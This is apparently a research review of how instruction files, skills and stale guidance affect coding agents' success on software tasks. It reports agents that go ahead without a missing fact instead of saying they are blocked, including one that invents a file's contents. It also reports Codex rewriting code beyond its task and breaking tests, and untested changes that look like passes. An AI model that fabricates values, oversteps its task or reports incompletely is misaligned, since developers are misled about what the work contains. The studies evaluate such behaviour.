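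Szulanski's barriers would rank differently for an agent. The reader's motivation should matter less, because an agent has no career to protect or rival department to resent, though the people who write the file still have reasons to withhold what they know. A capable model already knows the vocabulary and the general techniques, which removes much of the largest barrier. But the writer and reader are usually more distant than two units of one company, and the agent cannot casually ask the author a question. It may be able to ask the developer who gave it the task, but it must first notice that something is missing, and the developer may not know the answer either. If people do not know why their own practice works, even a better reader cannot learn the reason from their instructions.

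## Experiments that give agents written guidance or withhold it

An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, unlike a surgeon who has already used a checklist. Researchers can therefore give it the same task with and without an instruction file and attribute any consistent difference to the file. In most of these experiments, the task is to fix a bug or add a missing feature from the history of a real project. The researchers restore the code to its state before developers made the change, and count a run as a success if the agent's changes pass a set of tests. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks, draws on popular open-source Python projects.

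### Instruction files on ordinary coding tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues compared three conditions: no instruction file, a file the agent generated with its built-in command, and the file the project's developers wrote. None of the projects in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, had a developers' file, so the researchers also built a collection of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did. Four agents attempted every task once in each condition. The table gives the percentage of the 138 tasks that each agent solved.

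| Model and agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini, Codex | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

Developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with no file, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered success by about 2 points on these tasks (p = 0.37) and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The developers' files did beat the generated ones, by about 4 points (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues at first reported that files generally reduce success, but they dropped that finding from the revised paper. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) still repeats it.

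Generated files made runs 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks, and developers' files added nearly 20%. The agents followed the files' instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. Many files included a project overview, but agents given one did not reach the relevant code any sooner.

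*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models and also found that guidance had no measurable effect on success. The 288 scored runs covered 17 tasks from three Python projects, with three attempts at each task in each condition. The agent had no guidance, the developers' whole AGENTS.md in its prompt, or wiki pages about the project that it could open as needed. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and passed 53.3% of its runs with no guidance and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% with no guidance, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki.

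Khatri then looked at runs that had failed only one to four tests, where one more fact might have been enough to pass, and attributed the failures to a lack of skill. In one case the agent wrote a complete optimisation for a compiler but made a mistake in it. In another, the agent was supposed to make the software renew a login token before it expired, but instead made it retry after a failure.

Khatri's classification of the login case as a design choice is debatable, because one sentence saying that this project renews tokens in advance would have settled that choice. Khatri reran this task and one other near miss, 36 runs in all, and the developers' real files never turned a failure into a success. This shows only that those files lacked what the agents needed. Khatri leaves open whether a file written with the task in mind would have helped.

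One line in the file for the opshin compiler, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, does seem to have changed how Claude Code worked. The agent ran the full suite 3.7 times per run with no guidance, 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 times with the wiki, and took about a quarter less time with either one. But Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, in no more than five tasks, so it could be chance.

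Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, also found shorter runs. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, make 124 small changes from 10 projects, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run time was 29% lower, at 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median number of output tokens was 17% lower. They did not test whether the changes worked, though they checked 50 tasks to make sure the agent had made a real attempt. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, warns against reading these figures as evidence of better code.

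The savings are hard to reconcile with the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 took more steps and used 20% more reasoning tokens when given a developer-written file. Lulla and colleagues studied only projects whose files described the architecture and conventions, and only changes of up to 100 lines. Either choice might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

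### Skills and guides improved by trial

Skills, the packages of instructions that an agent opens when a task needs them, have had much larger effects in experiments. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 87 tasks in eight fields, among them finance, natural science and software. Experts prepared the skills for each task independently of the task itself, and skills may not contain the answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with skills and three times without. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

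Written skills raised success by 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which includes a great deal of code and mathematics but fewer specialised laboratory procedures. Short and medium-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. Skills made the results worse on 13 tasks. In the cases they examined, the skill prescribed either an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked or a method that the agent could not debug.

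Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting. They scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, and the writing used up effort that could have gone into the task. The skills they did use sometimes contained errors stated with confidence.

The average gain probably overstates how much skills would help on an ordinary task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The agents also had the right skills readily available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the same tasks and first told agents to load the right skills. Performance dropped substantially when the agents had to decide whether to load them, and dropped again when irrelevant skills were also available.

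Newer models still benefit from skills. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate set of runs updated in November, skills added 17.6 to 25.4 points for ten models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. These gains may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

A model can sometimes write useful guidance if it can test that guidance. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent ten bug-fixing tasks for a project, attempt each one with the current guide, judge its own attempts and propose corrections to the guide. The model repeated this for up to five rounds, keeping the guide under 3,000 characters. The same model, the small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks four times. It solved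 25.5% with no guide, 28.3% with the initial guide and 33.0% with the refined one.

The refined guide mainly helped the model produce changes that the tests could evaluate. It did so for 56% of tasks with the guide, compared with 42% without one. About 60% of those changes were correct in both conditions. Shepard and Albrecht found that 47% of the lines added by the refinement described general working habits, such as reproducing an error before trying to fix it. Another 30% named particular files or functions. The lines in this second group seem to have helped most when a bug report mentioned a feature that users see but the fix belonged in a less obvious part of the code.

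The guide came from a model working on public code, so it contained no private knowledge. It saved the agent some searching, which mattered because the researchers had limited the agent's context to about 16,000 tokens. An agent with a larger context might gain less. The method also worked poorly with a second small model, whose judgements of its own attempts were not informative enough to improve the guide.

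### Required facts and coherence debt

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built tasks so that, unlike in the previous experiments, they knew in advance exactly which facts each task depended on. They then supplied or withheld those facts.

They start from the observation that an edit to one file is correct only if it agrees with facts elsewhere, such as the new name of a function or a value that a test expects. They describe two channels that can supply these required facts. A fact may be in the agent's context, because the agent has read it or the harness has provided it, or it may be in the model's parametric memory. The number of required facts that neither channel supplies at the moment of an edit is the edit's *coherence debt*:

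D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts that the edit requires, R the set of facts in the context, and K the set in parametric memory. The formula gives the number of facts in C that are in neither R nor K.

Suppose removing the old status code from the shop's billing software requires four facts: how the programming language handles an unknown value, which files mention the code, how to run the billing tests, and that 40,000 stored invoices still use the code. The model learned the first in training and can find the second by searching. If the instruction file gives the test command, only the fact about the invoices is missing, so D = 1. The measure counts every missing fact equally, although an agent without this one could make all 40,000 invoices unreadable.

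Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries, so that no model could have learned about them in training, and asked models to update code from version 1 of a library to version 2. Each task had 12 requirements. In the invented Python library Kestrix, for example, `strict = True` had to become `mode = 'strict'`. When the models received only a general description of the task, with no files or tools, none of 154 trials met any of the requirements. When the prompt also contained the old code and a list of the changes, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of the 12 requirements, and 213 met all 12.

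This contrast is almost inevitable because nobody can guess invented names, and Mohammadi and colleagues treat it as a calibration of their method. The result of their test of parametric memory is more surprising. They asked models to update code that used Pydantic, a popular Python library, again without showing them any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the updated code passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 tests. The models came from seven families, so switching to another company's model would not have fixed the failures.

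The researchers then gave agents tools and a set of files to work in. The files formed eight independent groups, each built around an arbitrary number stored in a separate file. Each group had four tests. They removed the number from some of the groups.

| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

For each missing number, the agent failed exactly the four tests that depended on it. This is partly a result of the design, because an agent cannot work out an arbitrary number and the groups did not affect each other. In a real project, one missing fact could spoil many edits, or the agent might infer it from the surrounding code.

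Extra effort did not make up for missing facts. With every number available, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both got perfect scores, but Haiku processed 5.7 million tokens of input and Opus fewer than half a million. When the researchers withheld half the numbers, both models passed about half the tests.

The researchers detected no effect from a fact's position in the context. Agents used a number just as reliably when 128,000 characters of irrelevant text separated it from the instruction to use it. In another test, agents read 16 rules once and then followed them through as many as 96 further tasks. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a contrasting study by McMillan, in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on. The test of the 16 rules had only seven trials, and a simple program could check each rule, so it provides little evidence about rules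 that take judgement to apply.

### What agents do when a fact is missing

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether an agent that lacks a fact would stop and ask for it. They deleted the files that contained all eight numbers and recorded whether the agent said it could not proceed.

| Model and agent | Runs | Runs in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 | 8 |
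| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 6 | 0 |

In 29 of the 46 runs, the agent went ahead anyway. Three times, Haiku created the missing file and made up its contents. Elsewhere in the study, agents left placeholders or entered a number that had no source. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have seen nothing wrong.

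Eight runs are too few to estimate a model's rate precisely. An agent that reports the problem 70% of the time would still report it in all eight runs about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The results also can't distinguish the effect of the model from that of the harness for GPT-5 and GLM-5.2, because each ran in a different harness. But the models that ran in Claude Code shared a harness, and their rates still ranged from one run in eight to all eight.

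These results may also overstate how well agents would do in everyday work. The task depended on a missing file, so the agents had a good chance of noticing the gap. At the shop, nothing in the code suggests that a fact about old invoices is missing, so even an agent that reports every missing file could delete the status code without suspecting that it should ask.

### Why the results differ

Written guidance tends to help more when the agent has fewer other ways to get the same information. The table arranges the experiments on that basis. Their effect sizes are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ too much.

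| Experiment | Where else the agent could get the information | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | Code, other documentation, training | +2.4 points (not significant) |
| Shepard and Albrecht, refined guide | Code, but with little room to read it | +7.5 points |
| Li and colleagues, skills | Training, to some extent | +16.6 points |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, invented libraries | Nowhere | From no requirements met to at least 9 of 12 in almost every trial |

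Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the rest of the documentation from the projects, which left the instruction file as the agent's only written guide. Generated files, which had made no significant difference before, now raised success by about 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. This is probably because the generated files had largely repeated the documentation, while the developers had written theirs to go with it. The gain is small, and the researchers left Claude Code out of this test because of the cost.

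The two channels also help explain which lines changed what agents did. A line giving the location of the billing code saves the agent a search at most. But the agent can't learn from the code that the team prefers uv, and it can learn that the full tests take 20 minutes only by running them.

Mohammadi and colleagues also got a null result when they ran agents on 100 SWE-bench tasks, which come from real projects. How much of the related code an agent had read before its edits did not predict whether it succeeded. The models may have known these popular projects from training, which would fit the two-channel account. But the measure may also have been poor, because it tracked only files that import one another, and a task can depend on facts found elsewhere.

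Their account also shows why a team cannot simply put every required fact in the file, since different correct solutions require different facts. An agent that keeps the old status code readable needs to know about the 40,000 invoices. An agent that converts those invoices to a new code would also need to know whether the auditors allow anyone to alter them. Whoever writes the file would have to predict which solution the agent will choose. In the experiments with invented libraries, the task fixed the solution, so the researchers could supply every required fact in advance. Supplied facts must also agree with the code, since agents in the same study followed a written standard even where working code contradicted it.

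### What the null results could not detect

The experiments that found no effect had given the agent much of the knowledge it would otherwise have lacked before it started. Many of the problem reports that Gloaguen and colleagues collected were too vague to test, and some of the original pull requests had no description. They therefore had an agent write a detailed description of each task, based on the developers' actual solution. Each description specified the expected behaviour and, for new features, the exact wording of any messages, without giving away the solution.

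When they rewrote the SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate with no instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. A fuller task description helped far more than any instruction file did. In the billing example, a fuller description would probably have said that the shop must still be able to read old invoices, so the agent would not have needed a warning in the file. Lulla and colleagues also generated their task descriptions from the finished changes. Khatri used the developers' own descriptions, so rewriting cannot explain that null result. However, those descriptions were still of changes that somebody had already worked out.

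The tests also measured only whether the software behaved correctly. Gloaguen and colleagues told the agent that wrote their tests to ignore incidental choices such as variable names. They then edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks by hand to remove overly specific requirements, such as the exact text of an error message. This avoided penalizing an agent for solving the problem in its own way, but it left most conventions untested. An agent could add a dependency without asking or combine two changes in one pull request, against the shop's instruction file, and still pass. Nor would the tests show whether the senior engineer would accept the result. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for unusual coding practices, but their success rates hardly measure how well the files work for that purpose.

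Small effects could also have gone undetected. A rough calculation from the p-value of 0.21 suggests that the true effect of developers' files was between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 6. Khatri estimates that a study of 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The effect of a typical line in an instruction file is below these limits. If one task in 50 needs a line, and the agent always fails without it, the line changes the outcome of about three of the 138 tasks. That gain of 2 percentage points is close to what Gloaguen and colleagues measured for developers' files and could not distinguish from chance. If one task in 5,000 needs the line, there is less than a 3% chance that any of the 138 tasks would need it. A team can use such an experiment to learn whether its file helps with routine work,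 but not whether the file would prevent a rare and serious mistake.

The tasks that showed no effect also came from public projects in Python, which is well represented in models' training data. None of these experiments used private company code, where Bakal expects the gap in local knowledge to be widest.

Most of the models are out of date too. Anthropic has replaced Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that its benchmark archived Sonnet 4.5 in July 2026 and added Sonnet 5, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer models probably need even less help with public code, which would reduce the benefit of files that repeat what the code shows. They have no better access to a company's private facts, so they should still fail when a task depends on one that nobody has supplied. How often they would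 stop and ask is harder to predict, because the models Mohammadi and colleagues tested ranged from never asking to always asking.

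## How instruction files go out of date and what agents do then

Most of the researchers above gave agents accurate guidance or assumed it was accurate. In a real project, the code keeps changing after someone writes the instruction file, and many lines stay correct only if somebody updates them. Surveys of public projects show what teams put in these files and how often they revise them, and a few recent experiments test what agents do when the file is out of date.

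### What teams write down

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 files from 1,925 public repositories and read a sample of 332 to see what they covered. Of these, 75.9% explained how to test the project, 70.8% gave coding details such as style rules, and 68.1% described the architecture. Only 14.8% dealt with security and 14.5% with performance.

Shanto and colleagues sorted the contents of 3,387 files in four formats: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the equivalent files for the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The table gives the share of files with at least one section on each subject, averaged over the four formats.

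| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Things to do or avoid | 81.2% |
| Building, running and installing | 71.0% |
| Layout of the repository | 70.7% |
| Tests | 59.1% |
| Architecture | 54.6% |
| Security and secrets | 29.9% |
| Maintenance and when to update | 26.6% |
| Owners and contacts | 18.8% |

The most common subjects were similar in the two studies, but the percentages differed, probably because the studies defined their categories differently. Neither has a category for the reasons behind a rule, past incidents or exceptions, so neither measures how rare these are. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues derived their categories from the headings in real files, which suggests that few teams give reasons or history a separate section, though a reason could still appear briefly under another heading.

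At the invented online shop, the test command falls under one of the most common subjects. The accountant's unofficial veto over changes to invoice data falls under the rarest, and even a section on owners would probably name the head of engineering rather than the accountant. The 40,000 old invoices that still carry the deprecated status code don't fit any of these subjects well.

### How teams revise their files

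Many developers revise these files after writing them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 59% to 67% of files, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between changes was about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, and three days for Copilot's files.

Most changes add text. The researchers read 100 commits made after a file's creation, of which 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and no more than 19 removed any. Shanto and colleagues counted headings instead, and their figures total 4,297 added and 1,099 removed, or about four to one. This makes sense because developers add a line when they have just seen a need for it, but to delete one they have to be confident that nobody still needs it.

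Often only one person maintains an instruction file. Shanto and colleagues examined the history of 448 files and found that the median number of authors was one and that 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change. They looked only at changes made through pull requests in their dataset, so they may have missed others. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. These figures suggest that companies revise their files less than open-source projects do, though an unchanged file can still be correct.

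Projects that use several tools may have several instruction files to keep consistent. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject from different files in one repository, and 16.1% of the pairs gave guidance that would lead agents to behave differently. For example, the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the location-tracking app Dawarich specify different programs for checking the format of JavaScript code. Such differences may be deliberate, and half of the pairs concerned different parts of a project.

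### Finding stale references

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for stale lines with a program that Treude had earlier helped build to check README files. The program extracts the names of functions, files and scripts from an instruction file, then searches for each name in the current code and in the code from when the instruction file first appeared. It flags any name that was in the old code but is missing from the current code.

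The program flagged at least one reference in 82 of 356 repositories, or 23.0%. But it flagged only 230 of 18,048 references, or 1.27%, and the median affected repository had just one flagged reference. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The stale ones included a deleted conversion script and a function that developers had apparently renamed. The program also missed any reference added after the file's first version. False alarms raise the 23.0% figure and missed references lower it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

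A search for names missing from the code can find only some kinds of stale line. It would not find March's release-freeze dates if they were still in the shop's file in June. It would also find nothing wrong if `make ledger-check` still existed but no longer ran the refund tests.

Stale lines can last for weeks even in busy projects. Xu and Wu found that an AGENTS.md file in the repository of OpenAI's agent, Codex, contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes three smaller projects in detail, in which a stale line remained through 2, 4 and 13 later edits to its file. A recent edit therefore doesn't show that anyone has reread the rest of the file.

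### When the file and the code disagree

Mohammadi and colleagues built projects in which a written standard required one practice and the working code did the opposite. For example, the standard might require amounts of money in whole cents while the code divided them as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials. They still followed it when the researchers swapped the two practices and the standard required the worse one, so a general preference for good code cannot explain the result.

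Mohammadi and colleagues also compared a correct standard, a stale one and none, with ten trials of each. Agents wrote the code the better way in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with only the existing code as a guide, and 0% with the stale standard. The researchers conclude that deleting an outdated file of conventions is better than leaving it in place. The agents also picked up little from good code when nobody had stated the convention. On these figures, if every decision mattered equally, a standard that was correct for more than a third of decisions would still be better than none.

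Xu and Wu tested newer models on 40 small Python projects. In each one, the instruction file required one set of conventions while all the existing code used another. For instance, the file might specify `print` for messages when the code used a logging system. The agent had to add a feature, which meant choosing between the two conventions on four or five points. Each kind of convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so a model's own preference could not favour the file overall.

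Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice. They followed the file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%, and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the mismatch between the two in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In one run, its reply described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned the mismatch in only 2 of 80 runs.

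In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, the tests could no longer load a data type they relied on because Codex had replaced it.

Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's own instruction file, which both tools load for every project. In it, they told the agent to follow the existing code wherever the code and documentation conflicted, and to list each conflict in its reply. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Neither agent rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

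### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, with a note that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". The model sees the code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output because a web page or file might contain text planted to redirect the agent (prompt injection). As a result, a stale line in the instruction file also takes priority over the code.

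The added sentence worked as this explanation predicts, but an explicit rule about which source to follow would probably change an agent's choices even if the agent had preferred the file for another reason, such as its commanding tone. Claude Code's emphatic note is not essential, since Codex adds no such note and followed the file even more often. A stricter test would put the same convention in a document that the agent has to open for itself.

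The sentence could also do harm, because a file that disagrees with the code is not always out of date. A team that has just decided to replace `print` with logging may write the new rule first and convert the old code over several months. An agent that follows the existing code would add more of the `print` calls the team wants to remove. Xu and Wu studied only projects in which the file was the outdated source, so they did not measure this risk. The version history would often show whether the rule or the code changed last, but the sentence includes no instruction to check it. Asking for a list of disagreements is useful whichever source is right, because a developer can then decide which to follow.

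### Paths and commands that no longer work

Mehtiyev and colleagues took their three stale lines from real projects. One was a test command for a folder that the developers had since moved, one gave the old location of a piece of code, and one was a procedure for adding new code to a folder that had also moved. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fixed 22 small bugs in these projects with the line left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

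| Line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed | Bugs fixed with the stale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

The stale lines had no detectable effect on success. Whether an agent used a stale line depended on whether the task called for it. Every task in the first project ended with running the tests, whereas no task in the second needed the code whose location was out of date. When an agent did go to an old path, it usually found the right one, after a median of two more steps.

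The clearest effect of outdated instructions was extra work when the test command was stale. Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Removing the command also led to 7.8 calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests, so correcting the command was better than removing it.

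Mehtiyev and colleagues also found that the failing command often appeared to succeed. The agents had sent its output through a second program that displays only the first or last few lines. The computer reported success because the second program had worked, even though the first had found no tests to run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The printed output showed this, and Sonnet went on to run the real tests, but a harness that checked only the success signal would have accepted an untested change.

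In 732 runs, no agent corrected the instruction file or suggested that someone should. Agents used an old path in 133 runs and mentioned the problem in the final reply in only 21 of them. Their task was only to fix a bug, so they might well have corrected the file if asked. Leaving it alone was also defensible, and the shop would have required it, because its own file limits each pull request to one change. But if the agent doesn't tell anyone about the stale line, it will still be there in the next session.

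### Why a wrong convention does more harm than a wrong path

When an instruction file points to a folder that has moved, the agent gets an error or an empty result and can search for the new location. It usually gets no such signal when the file describes an outdated convention. Code that uses `print` runs as well as code that uses logging, and tests of the new feature will normally pass with either. The agent may notice that the existing code differs from the instructions, as Claude Code did in nearly every run, but the difference alone doesn't show whether the instructions or the code is out of date.

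This also makes the more harmful errors harder to find automatically. A script can check every path in an instruction file, and Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses should flag missing ones when they load it. But if a convention in the file differs from the code, a script can at most report the difference, and someone who knows the team's intentions has to decide which is right.

Some wrong commands also go unnoticed. The shop's `npm test` runs normally and reports success while skipping the billing tests. An agent with a list of March's freeze dates could release a billing change during June's freeze. The release script would work as usual, and the accountants would be the first to notice the mistake. Running the code wouldn't reveal errors in much of the local knowledge in the billing example, because that knowledge concerns people, schedules and stored records.

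### How many instructions a model can follow

Since teams mostly add lines, their files tend to grow, and a model may overlook some of the instructions in a long one. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. In *Instruction Capacity*, a review of this research, Kutomanov (2026) describes how some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. At 150 to 200 instructions, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

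Those limits are out of date for this test. Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, repeated it in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the test harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half of 5,000, while GPT-5.5 included 99%. The median instruction file in Zarzycki's census was only 818 words long, so few files contain close to 500 separate instructions.

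But including a word is an unusually easy instruction to follow, because it applies to every report, rarely conflicts with including another word and takes no judgement. Arize accepts that its result does not prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested more varied rules, from 10 to 160 at a time. Once there were 80 rules, according to Kutomanov, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one.

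That sounds worse than it is, because an answer fails if it breaks even one rule. A model that independently followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of answers (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017). At 99% per rule, it would do so in about 45%. A typical coding task also involves only some of the lines in an instruction file. But *AGENTIF* (2025), which used the longer and more complicated instructions of real agent applications, also found that models did worse as length and the number of requirements increased. Kutomanov reports that even the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

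### The length and layout of the file

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether the layout of an instruction file affects how well an agent follows one simple rule, to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. He varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether a second file contradicted the rule across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of which ran Sonnet 4.6.

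The file's length, the rule's position in it and a contradictory instruction in a second file had no detectable effect on how often the agent followed the rule. The agent followed it in 60.0% of functions when the file was 25 lines long and in 64.0% when it was 500 lines long. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule at the top of a 250-line file and 61.8% with it at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 64.1% with the contradictory instruction and 63.7% without it.

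These results do not support Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, at least for a single easy rule. McMillan measured only one instruction, so the results do not show that an agent would follow everything in a 500-line file. The experiment could also have missed effects smaller than about 6 percentage points from position or the number of files.

The overall level of compliance is more worrying than the layout. Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so the rule clearly had an effect. But even with the file, the agent ignored the rule in about a third of functions, though it could hardly have misunderstood it. Opus 4.7 followed the rule in 82.0% of the functions it wrote, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

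Compliance depended much more on the task. It was 71.3% when the agent built a new page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The existing code contained no such comments, which may have made the agent less likely to add them, but one pair of tasks is not enough evidence to be sure. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. McMillan noticed this only after collecting the data, and the pattern was uneven, with a steep decline in one task and no overall decline in another.

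A team can catch missing comments with a script that rejects any function without one. A rule such as "ask the billing team before deleting anything that stored records use" would be much harder to enforce with a script, because the script would have to detect what the stored records use.

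## Tests in which the needed fact is written in no document

An instruction to ask the billing team works only if the agent can find someone who knows the answer. Other records may still contain evidence of a fact that is missing from the instruction file. The experiments above mostly either supplied a fact or removed it completely, and many agents guessed when they didn't have it. Two benchmarks from 2026 let the agent recover the missing fact. In Era by Eon, the agent has to work it out from a company's records. In Incognita, the agent has to get it from other people, played by a language model.

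### A promise on a recorded call

A company called Eon created Era by Eon, and its researchers also ran the tests described here. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) explains how code generates a fictional company, fills its business software with records and computes the exact answer to each question from those records. An agent can read the sales data, support tickets, call transcripts and documents, but cannot change them.

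The original questions state the rules for working out the answer. The four strongest models answer 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly when they can run code, so these questions hardly distinguish between them. Eon's researchers then added eight questions that each depend on a hidden fact, one that appears in neither the question nor any document. The obvious place to look gives a different answer, but evidence elsewhere in the company's data points to the right one.

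One of the eight asks what service credit (a discount for poor service) the company owes a customer named Dovewood Analytics. This is how code creates the question and how the agent has to solve it.

1. The code looks for a customer that reported urgent problems in at least two different months of one contract. It picks Dovewood, which did so in four months of a contract running from September 2023 to September 2024.
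2. It invents a promise of five percentage points off for each such month, up to 15%, starting from the first of those months. It stores the result in a file that the agent cannot read.
3. It leaves the contract record as it was, showing a credit of 0%.
4. It adds a remark to the end of one of Dovewood's 23 recorded calls. An employee states the rule of the promise and says, "I'll own that it is not in the contract paperwork yet".
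5. The agent has to find this remark and count the months in the support tickets. Four months at five points each make 20%, so the limit of 15% applies. The discount runs for ten months, from December 2023 to September 2024.

The answer counts as correct only if it gives the right percentage, starting month and number of months. An agent that reads only the contract will answer 0%.

The researchers tested six models, each in two agent programs, only one of which could run code. Each of these twelve agents attempted the eight questions three times, for 24 runs per agent. They got the service credit right in 10 of 36 runs. The best agent was Claude Fable 5.1 in the program that could not run code, with 18 of 24 runs correct. GPT-6 Astra got 13 right without code and 12 with it, and none of the other four models got more than 6.

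The fairest comparison between the two sets of questions keeps the model and the program the same. With code, Fable 5.1 correctly answered 25 of the 27 questions that stated their rules, but it was correct in only 15 of its 24 runs on hidden facts. Running code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 on the questions with stated rules and made no real difference on those with hidden facts. An agent can use code to read thousands of records quickly, but it still has to work out which of them the company relies on.

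### Choosing between similar records

The eight questions differ in the kind of evidence they offer.

| Evidence for the hidden fact | Questions | Correct runs, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| A remark on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 (38%) |
| Signs of which similar record is the right one | 3 | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| Rules that an old report followed without stating them | 1 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

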